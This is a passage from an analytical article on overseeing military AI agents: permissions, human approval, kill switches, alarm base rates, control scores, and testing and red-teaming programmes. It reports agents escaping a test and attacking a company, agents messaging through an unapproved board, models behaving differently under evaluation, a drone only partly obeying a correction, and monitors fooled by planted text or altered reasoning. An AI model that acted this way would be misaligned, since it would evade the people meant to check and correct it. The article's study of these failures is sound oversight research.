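A thief who copies the credential at 06:55 has five minutes to use it and can't alter anything, but someone who controls the agent is harder to stop because the agent can request another credential. The agencies recommend making agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. This would expose a tampered program, but an agent misled by planted text would still pass because its code is unchanged.

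Giving an agent its own identity doesn't determine whose clearance applies when it serves several people. The agencies also warn of the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets an agent to use permissions that they themselves lack. One cautious rule would be to release a record only if both the officer and the agent are allowed to see it.

Least privilege also has drawbacks. If the officer's request mentions only drones and the access service applies it literally, the agent never opens the engineers' log and the crane lorry remains misidentified as a launcher. Short-lived credentials are also awkward for a unit that loses its connection and can't renew them. A headquarters could reasonably grant permission to read routine logs more freely than permission to change records or send messages.

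### Approval and reversal

The agencies want people to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. System designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Agreement between agents may add little if they all run on the same model and read the same record. As the cargo ship case showed, the person needs the original sources and enough time to read them.

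To make mistakes reversible, engineers keep earlier versions of the system so that they can return to one that worked. An agent that is unsure should stop and refer the matter to a person. Software can easily restore an earlier common operating picture, but it can't bring back a supply column that has already left because of a faulty one, and no one can undo a leak. So staff should judge reversibility by what people may do with an agent's output, as well as by whether the database has an undo command.

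### Army Cyber Command's agents

US Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks and attacks those of opponents, has described in some detail how it widens its agents' permissions. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, to build agents for its own work. These agents look for intruders and analyse network data, unlike a search agent at a headquarters, but the question of when to trust them is much the same.

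The task force trains each agent for a role that a person normally fills, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder). The agent has to qualify for the role before it gets a mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*. It first works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach the real network. People check and retrain it before letting it work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. "As they get trained and learn, we open the framework up," the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October, quoted in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).

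By August, 17 teams of agents were scanning the network every day, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*. The task force avoided the leading commercial models, partly to show that the Army could build such agents itself. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. In October, Eubank said that all work still had a human in the loop.

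This is close to the agencies' advice to start with little access and expand it gradually. The tasks are further from what the agencies advise, because hunting intruders on a military network is sensitive work and attacking someone else's network is not low-risk.

The human checks may also be less thorough than they sound. Every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. But Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what takes an analytics support officer six months, so each day's output would equal three months of the officer's work. Unless people can check the work far faster than they could do it, they can review only a sample.

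Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". That is encouraging, but how much it shows depends on how many tasks they have done and how closely people watched them. If an agent completes 300 tasks without straying, its true rate of straying could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent doing 10,000 tasks a week would stray about 100 times a week. The allied agencies add that some models behave differently while being evaluated, so an agent that behaves well under daily supervision may not do so after the supervision ends.

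Eubank also said that the command treats each agent "just like a human operator". This is a sensible way to limit what new agents may do. But an agent can change overnight if engineers replace its model, and all copies of an agent share the same flaws. A qualification should therefore lapse when the model changes, and the board should be ready to remove permissions as well as grant them.

### Project Griffin

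Project Griffin would let agents act against intruders as well as find them. In August the Army asked companies for software that reads its network sensors and carries out seven kinds of defensive command, from temporary firewall blocks to repairing vulnerable programs. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists the safeguards the Army required:

- administrators can set how confident the software must be before it responds in a given way;
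- a "master kill switch" stops the more serious pending actions within seconds;
- an "undo" function reverses commands the agents have triggered;
- an automatic record covers every action.

These measures match the agencies' advice on reversal and logging quite well. However, the kill switch can only stop actions that haven't happened yet, and an artillery unit could go ten minutes without orders before a firewall block is undone. An enemy might also try to make a headquarters' normal traffic look like an attack so that the agents cut the Army's own link.

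Wayne Sok, the Army's product manager for defensive cyber warfare, worried that vulnerable agents "roaming around" would give attackers more targets. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident Sok called a "reality check". The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in that test had communicated through an unapproved message board.

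*Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a small pilot, worth $2.6 million in total. World Wide Technology plans to connect the agents to security tools partly through MCP, a standard that the Defense Intelligence Agency is also adopting.

### What a 90% detection rate leaves out

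An agent that acts on alarms needs them to be accurate. The Army already has an AI monitor called Panoptic Junction, which analyzes how a system is built, identifies its weakest points and directs monitoring tools at them. *Forging the Future*, an Army article (Roman, 2025), gives the prototype's success rate in detecting malicious activity as 87%. In October 2026 Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, put the rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA, which took the figure from another publication.

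Neither account gives the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless events the monitor flags by mistake), so readers cannot tell how often an alarm is real.

Suppose a network records a million events, of which 100 are malicious. The monitor detects 90 of them and misses 10. Suppose it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless events, which is 9,999. It has now raised 10,089 alarms, and 90 of them are real, or about 0.9%. In general:

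share of alarms that are real = (m × d) / (m × d + h × f)

Here m is the number of malicious events, d the share of them that the monitor detects, h the number of harmless events, and f the false-alarm rate. The result is so low because harmless events outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to 1. Changing only the false-alarm rate gives these results:

| Harmless events flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
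|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

For nine in ten alarms to be real, the monitor can flag only one in 100,000 harmless events. Catching more malicious events hardly helps, because if the monitor caught all 100 but still flagged 1% of the harmless events, only 1% of its alarms would be real.

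At five minutes per alarm, an analyst would need 841 hours to check the alarms in the first row and a little over eight hours to check those in the last. An agent could check the first row's alarms much faster, but if it blocked a connection after every alarm, it would cut off 111 harmless connections for each attack it stopped. A second monitor could recheck the alarms. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would confirm 81 of the real alarms and about 100 of the false ones, so 45% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

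The million events and the 1% are assumptions, and Panoptic Junction may do far better. The Army seems to know that false alarms matter. When the prototype phase ended, Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, who then led Army Cyber Command, told DefenseScoop that the next pilot would work on "false positive reduction", and the Griffin request calls for software that can distinguish real threats from false ones. Barrett also said that any attacks the prototype missed were either unsuccessful or could count as benign. That explanation is a little too convenient, because a harmless event shouldn't count as a missed attack, and a failed attack still shows that someone is trying to get in.

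### Permissions by type of work in a Brazilian proposal

Army Cyber Command widens an agent's permissions as its record improves. A September 2026 plan for Brazil's navy, army and air force would instead tie permissions to the kind of work. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe four levels:

- In administrative work, agents may search and combine non-sensitive records fairly freely, but can only write reports.
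- In strategic work, they may read high-level intelligence and plans, and produce analyses and scenarios.
- In operational work, they may combine command-and-control data for a whole theatre and propose actions, which the operational commander must approve.
- In tactical work, they may read a unit's sensors in real time and issue alerts and suggestions, while people keep direct control of anything that affects weapons.

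The plan adds five technical safeguards. The system does not let data from less trusted sources change how an agent treats internal sources. Every instruction must come from an authenticated person or system in the chain of command. Software continuously checks that the agent is still doing its assigned task. Agents verify the identity and integrity of other agents and tools before exchanging information with them. Designers mark in advance the points where a person must approve a recommendation before it takes effect.

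The Brazilian plan's measures overlap heavily with the allied guidance, but the plan allows agents to do sensitive work from the start and relies on approval to contain the risk. That suits a headquarters better than a ban on sensitive tasks, which would leave its agents little to do.

The administrative level may be the weak point. Braga and colleagues treat logistics and maintenance records as non-sensitive, but an agent could combine them to reveal a secret, as in the air-defence example. Authenticating instructions also doesn't stop forged facts, such as the false "verified source" line, so much of the protection depends on how well the first safeguard separates the data.

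The plan is a concept without a prototype. Among other tests, the team proposes to measure the burden of human oversight by how often people overrule the agents and how long approval takes. Official announcements tend to leave this out, but it is useful because a system that offers options "within seconds" saves little time if a careful approval takes an hour.

### A running score for human control

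Both approaches set permissions before an agent acts. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, argues that control can weaken during a mission and that commanders should measure it continuously. Sahoo's Control Quality Score combines six measurements, each from 0 to 1:

- how closely the agent's reading of an order matches what the operator meant;
- how much its behaviour changes when the operator corrects it;
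- how closely its beliefs match the operator's;
- how much of its allowance for irreversible actions is left;
- how recently the agent and the operator compared their pictures of the situation;
- what share of the agents in a group still respond and behave consistently.

The score is the lowest of the six results, so a good result can't offset a bad one. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they stop acting on their own. Software outside the agents enforces these limits, so no argument an agent makes can override them.

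The budget for irreversible actions is the most practical part. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (irreversible). If the commander sets a budget of 5 and a message to an allied headquarters scores 0.25, the agent has to stop for fresh permission after 20 messages. This catches a series of small steps that a reviewer might approve one by one without noticing where they lead. But Sahoo gives read-only database searches a score of 0, so the budget would not catch an agent that assembled a secret from harmless records.

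Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, three drones accept it as real, and the score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander orders the drones to ignore the target. One acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, and the score falls to 0.58, which restricts all eight to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs and flags the false source, and by minute 45 the score is back to 0.86.

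The story works because the commander doubts the target. The third measurement compares the agent's beliefs with the operator's, not with the truth. If a decoy fools both, they agree and the score stays high. If the agent is right and the commander is wrong, the score falls, and a reset could erase the agent's correct belief. Before the Minab strike, commanders set aside warnings that a score like this might have recorded as a loss of control.

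Sahoo acknowledges that nobody has calibrated the six measurements and that watching them could overload operators. An enemy could also lower the score to make the agents stop working, which Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance". For now, the framework is most useful as a list of things to log in an exercise. Its thresholds need evidence before anyone relies on them in combat.

### Fear and speed

The allied agencies conclude that organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until standards and testing mature. They say current methods for evaluating agents are so incomplete that reliable validation is nearly impossible. Pugh, by contrast, said, "We can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears," according to MeriTalk (2026). He argues that attackers will use AI whatever rules defenders adopt. Hegseth similarly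 argued that moving too slowly is the greater risk.

Pugh's case is stronger for network defence than for most military work. An intruder with AI agents can do a lot of damage while a human analyst reads the first alarm, so waiting for approval has a downside that the agencies' rule doesn't fully account for. By contrast, a commander deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher often has time to look again.

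But speed helps only if the alarms are accurate. At the assumed false-alarm rate, a fast agent would mostly disrupt its own side, and an enemy could provoke it into doing so. Army officials act more cautiously than some of their speeches suggest. AFCEA reported that Pugh himself said autonomous responses raise policy and legal questions, and Eubank has asked whether "we as humans" are ready to let an agent take action.

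A sensible compromise would set different limits on Griffin's seven commands. An agent could block a suspicious outside address for ten minutes without approval, provided the block ends automatically and can't affect links that carry orders or warnings. It should wait for a person's approval before changing the software on a computer that directs artillery, because a bad repair may be hard to reverse during a battle. By the same reasoning, an agent at a headquarters could fetch and label reports unasked, but would need approval to change the common operating picture that everyone else works from.

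## A review of how agents for command and control are tested

Anyone who sets limits for an agent needs to know how it behaves, and the allied agencies doubt that current methods can show this reliably. Richard and colleagues examined the reasons in August 2026. They started from the Pentagon's promise to test Agent Network rigorously and asked how much confidence in command and control agents established tests can justify.

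The researchers read 26 public documents on testing military AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what the tester examines, at which stage, and against what standard. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these methods rely on. They also interviewed a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy. They concluded that the features that make agents useful weaken all eight assumptions.

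### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and the argument that the evidence supports the claim in real use. For example, a navy might want an agent to keep track of the ships around a group of its own warships:

- **Claim:** The agent shows at least 90% of the ships within 100 nautical miles.
- **Evidence:** In test runs in March, it showed 96% of them on average.
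- **Argument:** The agent at sea is the one the testers examined, and it uses the same sensors in similar conditions, so it should do about as well.

By July the agent has saved four months of notes and gained access to an allied navy's reports. The March result is still accurate, and the commander still needs the claim to be true, but the result no longer supports the claim because the agent at sea differs from the one tested.

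Richard and colleagues think this is the main weakness in assurance cases for agents. It is easy to overlook because the file still contains a clear claim and a good test result. More tests of the March version would add evidence but would not fix the argument.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

The eight assumptions fall into four groups. Specifiability means that testers can describe a system well enough in advance to design tests for it, and stability means that the description stays accurate. Composability means that tests of the parts are a good guide to how the whole system behaves. Supervisability means that a person can control the system while it runs.

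| Group | What established tests assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and test examples of each | Find new ways to reach its goal |
| Specifiability | Testers know which inputs the system will receive | Choose its own sources |
| Specifiability | The system's connections are fixed before approval | Gain new tools, databases and partner agents |
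| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Base each step on the steps before it |
| Stability | A test result stays valid until someone declares a change | Change its behaviour as its memory grows |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | Reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Parts that work alone will work together | React to whatever another agent writes |
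| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to step in | Act too fast, or in ways too hard to follow |

### When the agent chooses what it sees

Nobody can test every case, so testers group similar cases and try one from each group. In one of the review's hypothetical scenarios, an agent recommends moving units around a theatre. One recommendation would move a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another would remove the unit that screens the main force, an hour before that force attacks. Both reassign a single unit, so a tester might put them in one group and try only the harmless one.

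In another scenario, the maritime agent chooses which ships, aircraft and allied networks to query, which makes its test results harder to explain. Suppose it is 96% accurate in clear weather and 88% accurate in fog, but in fog it also relies on a patrol aircraft instead of the ships' radar. Either the fog or the change of source may have caused the drop. The testers could repeat the trial with the sources fixed, but they would then be testing the agent without its ability to choose sources.

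Testers may also judge an agent against a picture it helped to make. Suppose an area contains 50 ships, and only an acoustic sensor that the agent never queries can detect ten of them. The agent shows the other 40. If the testers check only those 40, they will confirm that all of them exist and are in the right places, and the agent will get a perfect score despite finding only 80% of the ships.

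To check whether an agent shows ships' positions correctly, testers need a record that the agent had no part in making, such as position logs collected from every ship after an exercise. Enemy ships don't supply logs in wartime, so a staff can only check samples, for example by sending an aircraft over an area that the agent shows as empty.

### New connections after approval

In the review's coalition scenario, agents from several countries report to a shared orchestrator. Another country then joins with its own secrecy rules, rules of engagement and chain of authority. The orchestrator's test certificate lists the old connections, so it is out of date as soon as the new country connects. The old boundary also showed what each country was responsible for, and the new connection may have changed those responsibilities without any national authority deciding to change them.

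Testing every new arrangement is rarely possible. Ten connections that may each be working or broken have 1,024 possible combinations, and an eleventh doubles that to 2,048. Software testers often cover every pair or every group of three connections instead, which takes far fewer tests. This works if most failures involve only a few factors at once, which nobody has confirmed for groups of agents.

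New connections affect data security as well as accuracy. The experiments with planted text and forged labels showed that correctly formatted data can still mislead an agent. Checking that the new country's reports have valid dates and positions therefore does not show that they are safe for the agent to read.

### Changes that nobody declares

An agent with a memory can change its behavior even when its software stays the same. For example, on Monday the maritime agent guesses that an unidentified vessel is a fishing boat and saves the guess. By Friday it has stopped querying radar about that vessel because its notes list the vessel's identity as settled.

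Established practice is to retest a system after a declared change, such as a software update. When an agent changes through its memory, there is nothing to declare, so the old approval stands. Clearing the memory at every change of watch would restore the version that passed the tests, but the next officer would lose the continuous picture that the navy wanted from the agent. Most monitoring wouldn't detect the change, because it checks for changes in the incoming data, not in how the agent uses them.

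The agent's objective may shift too. In another scenario, an agent coordinates strategic, operational and tactical headquarters and reorders priorities as a campaign develops. If it diverts fuel from one brigade to another, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent. Either way, the instruction would be the same, and lower headquarters would rearrange their work around it. Researchers have proposed ways to measure this kind of drift, but there is no standard measure.

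### Errors over 20 steps

In the review's planning scenario, two staffs give an agent the same problem and receive different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. Small differences at an early step can change what the agent does later, so results tend to vary more on long tasks than on short ones.

A simple calculation shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose the maritime agent takes 20 steps to update its picture and gets each one right 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

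0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So about a third of the updates contain at least one error. With 50 steps, the chance of no error falls to 36%. For 95% of 20-step updates to be free of errors, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

Real steps aren't independent, because each one uses the results of earlier steps. If the agent mistakes a tanker for a warship at step 4, it may look for escorts at step 5 and decide at step 6 that two nearby trawlers are escorts. A single cause, such as a jammed sensor, can also spoil several steps at once. But the agent may correct itself at step 12 by comparing the tanker with a satellite picture. The true success rate could therefore be higher or lower than 67%.

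Dependence between errors also affects how much a test proves. Suppose testers watch 50 runs of 20 steps each and find that 20 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, so the agent got 98% of them right. If the errors are independent, they should affect about 17 of the 50 runs. But all 20 might come from one run that went wrong at the start, in which case the other 49 runs had no errors.

In the second case, the testers have much less evidence than 1,000 steps suggests. They have seen one failure in 50 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate from below 0.1% to almost 11% at 95% confidence. Testers should therefore count whole runs and reset the agent's memory before each one, or the runs won't be independent.

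### Sound parts and a faulty whole

Engineers normally test the parts of a system first and then check how they work together. This works when a fixed specification describes what passes between the parts. But agents often pass each other free-form text, so an agent in a group may receive input its testers never tried.

In the review's example, a planning agent delegates supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents. Each returns a sensible plan, but the supply plan might have a brigade crossing a river on Tuesday while the strike plan assumes it has crossed by Monday. The conflict appears only when the planning agent combines the plans. Human staffs used to catch many such conflicts by talking to one another, but the planning agent has replaced those conversations.

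Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two AI models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's requests. When the attacker used the two together, 43% of the attempts produced unsafe output. This shows that testers can't approve a group of agents just because each one has passed. The figure doesn't predict how often a headquarters' agents would fail, because the attacker was combining the models on purpose to misuse them.

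Testing the whole group of agents is necessary but difficult. Another cited study examined ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs, so a tester could mistake a lucky run for a better design.

### Approval at the agent's pace

The review's example for supervisability is a hypothetical agent that continually recommends new tasks for units across a theatre. Officers have to judge as many recommendations as the agent produces. At 120 an hour, one officer has 30 seconds for each, and the pace rises in heavy fighting, when mistakes may matter most.

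Officers can approve most recommendations without checking them, so the researchers suggest recording which ones officers reject, and why. They also cite studies of people supervising remotely operated ships and other vehicles, in which the time available to react often predicted success better than experience did. Slowing the agent down may therefore help officers more than extra training would.

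### Narrower claims for a maritime agent

Richard and colleagues found no public evidence to support a broad claim such as "the agent is reliable". They think testers could support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature. The example of the maritime agent, which uses invented numbers, shows how this might work.

The navy would first set limits on the mission. It might use the agent only to advise one group of warships, with five named sources, no more than 200 vessels within 100 nautical miles, and light jamming. The testers would sample conditions within these limits, and the approval would apply only within them. Developers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. A navy has a harder job because its enemy can change the conditions on purpose. An enemy who learned of the 200-vessel limit could send out 150 small decoys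 to push the count past it. Separate software should therefore warn the officer when conditions exceed the limits.

The testers would also check the agent's whole sequence of steps. The agent might find a ship by asking a hidden submarine to transmit, which could reveal the submarine. Or it might correctly guess a ship's position without querying anything. A test of only the final picture would pass both runs. A rule such as "query a sensor that covers the area before deleting a ship" would catch some of these faults, and a program can check it regardless of how the agent words its reports.

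Testers can have another AI model assess the record of steps that require judgment, but such judges are not yet accurate enough to certify an agent. In research that the review cites, altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence what the agent writes might also fool the judge, so testers should check a sample of its verdicts themselves.

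Some rules should apply at sea too. A program outside the agent can examine each action and block those that break a rule. It could stop the agent from contacting the submarine during radio silence, or from marking a position as "observed" when no sensor reported it. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software follows precise rules like these, but they can't prove that the agent understands the commander's intent, because nobody can state that intent precisely enough.

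The testers could measure variation by replaying one recorded watch 100 times with the same model, sources and starting memory. The agent might show 96% of the ships on average and at least 90% in 95 of the runs, but only about 80% in the other five. Someone who saw only the average would miss those five runs. A commander who knew about them might keep a human lookout for the most dangerous approaches.

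The true number of ships is unknown during an operation, but software can monitor the agent's behaviour, such as how many sources it queries per update. The software should compare this behaviour with a fixed standard from the tests. If the standard were adjusted every week, the agent could gradually go from querying five sources to two without causing an alarm.

### Approval that expires

The last of these measures is to set an end date for approval and make someone responsible for it. The navy might approve the maritime agent for 90 days and name the officer who decides whether to renew. Approval would end sooner if engineers changed the model, someone connected a new source, or the agent's behaviour moved outside the range measured in the tests. The review borrows this idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators keep checking systems in service.

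To help make that decision, the navy could keep a frozen copy of the agent, with the memory it had when it passed, and give it a sample of the live sensor data. If the copy labelled a vessel "unidentified" and the working agent labelled it "fishing boat", the staff could look for the saved note that caused the difference, remove it, and run the case again to see whether the label changed. Like deleting a forged tip from memory, this requires a record of where each note came from.

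A ship could lose the use of its agent during a battle if the agent's approval expired, so the crew would need to practise maintaining the tactical picture by hand. The navy could also reduce interruptions by approving some routine changes to the agent in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices.

The commander would then receive a claim such as "Until 30 June, with these five sources and no more than 200 vessels, the agent can be expected to show at least 90% of the ships in about 95 runs out of 100." This is less reassuring than calling the agent "reliable", but the staff can check the claim and know when to stop relying on it.

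### How strong the review's own evidence is

The review covers only what armed forces have published. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that secret programmes may use better methods and that experienced testers may do things no manual describes. They also chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They share their dataset only on request, so readers can't easily check how they got from 240 practices to eight assumptions.

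A more serious limit is that the team did not test any agents. The researchers inferred the strain on established methods by comparing the methods' assumptions with what agents can do. This comparison shows where tests could mislead, but not how often or by how much. Both probably depend heavily on the agent's design. An agent with three fixed sources, no partner agents and a memory that is cleared every day would come close to meeting most of the eight assumptions. A navy could choose such a design to make testing easier, but it would lose some of the benefits of using an agent.

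Armed forces rely on human staff officers, who break many of the same assumptions. One could also raise this as an objection, but it supports the review's view that approval should be continuous, because armed forces don't rely on an entrance examination alone. They also train officers, watch them at work and remove those who perform badly.

The largest gap is human supervision, which the researchers identify as a problem but do not assess. They explain that assessing it requires experiments with people, and that nobody can say whether an officer trusts an agent too much without first measuring how well the agent performs. This is reasonable, but their assessment leaves out the safeguard that official promises about these agents depend on most. They conclude that, until criteria exist, the promise of oversight rests on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator oversees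 anything.

### SABER and red-teaming

Red-teaming can supply evidence that ordinary tests miss. A red team is a group that plays the enemy, with permission, to find out how a system fails. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, is building a red team for military AI, meant to serve as an example, through its programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy would seldom have those advantages.

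The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told companies in March 2025 that red-teaming of AI in realistic military conditions did not exist. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) listed what was missing: tools, procedures, testing grounds and proper guidelines for certifying AI red teams. The Pentagon's ordinary cyber testing, by contrast, already had a sequence of stages ending in a simulated attack.

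SABER's plan has two nine-month series of exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle crossing rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. The team may combine physical objects such as decoys with cyber intrusion, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI model. Each series includes four experiments, so the team can learn from one and try again.

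DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with this formula:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, converted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c add to 1. Suppose an attack cuts the vehicle's average speed from 20 to 10 kilometres an hour, so P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack faster and T falls to 0.2, R rises to 2.5.

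That is a 25% improvement, although the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. The score is useful for judging a red team, since attacks that take few resources and little time are a greater threat. But a commander deciding whether to use the vehicle would also need to see P separately.

SABER will also vary how much the attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none. In the experiments with forged data, the attackers knew how the agent's data was laid out. Similar tests of agents could help settle whether such attacks work without that knowledge.

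However, SABER does not cover the agents that Richard and colleagues describe. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and cyber attacks on command-and-control nodes from the programme. In the bridge example, the red team might make the drone's recognition software mistake a crane lorry for a launcher, but it would not attack the search agent that reads the drone's report. The programme will test poisoned data pipelines, but it does not guarantee that the system's owners will retrain their models on the poisoned data. It will give those owners feedback but will not develop defences.

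The work is still fairly new. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists another award, for $4.7 million, dated 1 February 2026. If the 24-month programme began about then, it will end in early 2028. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, and DARPA must approve any publication, so outsiders may learn little about the results.

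A version of SABER for agents would be a sensible next step. Its red team could place a decoy by the bridge, send in a false tip that supports it and jam the radar that might expose it. Each trick might fail alone, but together they would test whether the agent and its officers look for independent evidence. DARPA hopes that the Pentagon's operational testing office and US Cyber Command, among others, will take over SABER's methods. The testing office may struggle to do so after its reported staff cuts.

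### What official guidance adds

The Department of Defense has also published two guidebooks on developmental testing, which engineers do while a system is still in development. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* came out in February 2025, and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September 2025. A separate department manual covers operational testing, in which military users try a system in realistic conditions.

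Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, say the February guidebook covers subjects such as data, synthetic data and how much of a model testers can see. They place guidebooks below the Pentagon's instructions and manuals, which set out what is required. They were already looking for people to help with a second version. The Department of Defense's developmental testing office says on its website that formally approved policy for AI is not yet available, and directs testers to the guidebook in the meantime. Because the guidebook's tests are recommended rather than required, a programme manager in a hurry may find them easier to skip.

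Official thinking seems to be moving towards the review's conclusions. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, slides prepared for the same office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) recommend treating testing as a process that starts early in a system's life instead of as a single event. Britain's Ministry of Defence published testing guidance in January 2026, and Richard and colleagues took their definition of testing and evaluation from it. In that definition, testers gather evidence to understand and improve a system as well as to show that it is safe and fit for purpose.

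Some evidence on supervision may come from the US Air Force's DASH experiments, in which military crews test AI tools for command and control. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a two-week event near Las Vegas where a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. Software developers worked beside them, and researchers collected data on the crew's workload. The organisers said a well-designed team of people and machines can free some of an operator's attention, but the article gives no measurements.

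Later experiments could test whether operators use that attention to check the AI, by planting errors and gradually increasing the pace of recommendations. If a crew caught nine out of ten errors at 20 recommendations an hour but only three out of ten at 60, the Air Force would have a basis for limiting how often an agent may ask for approval.
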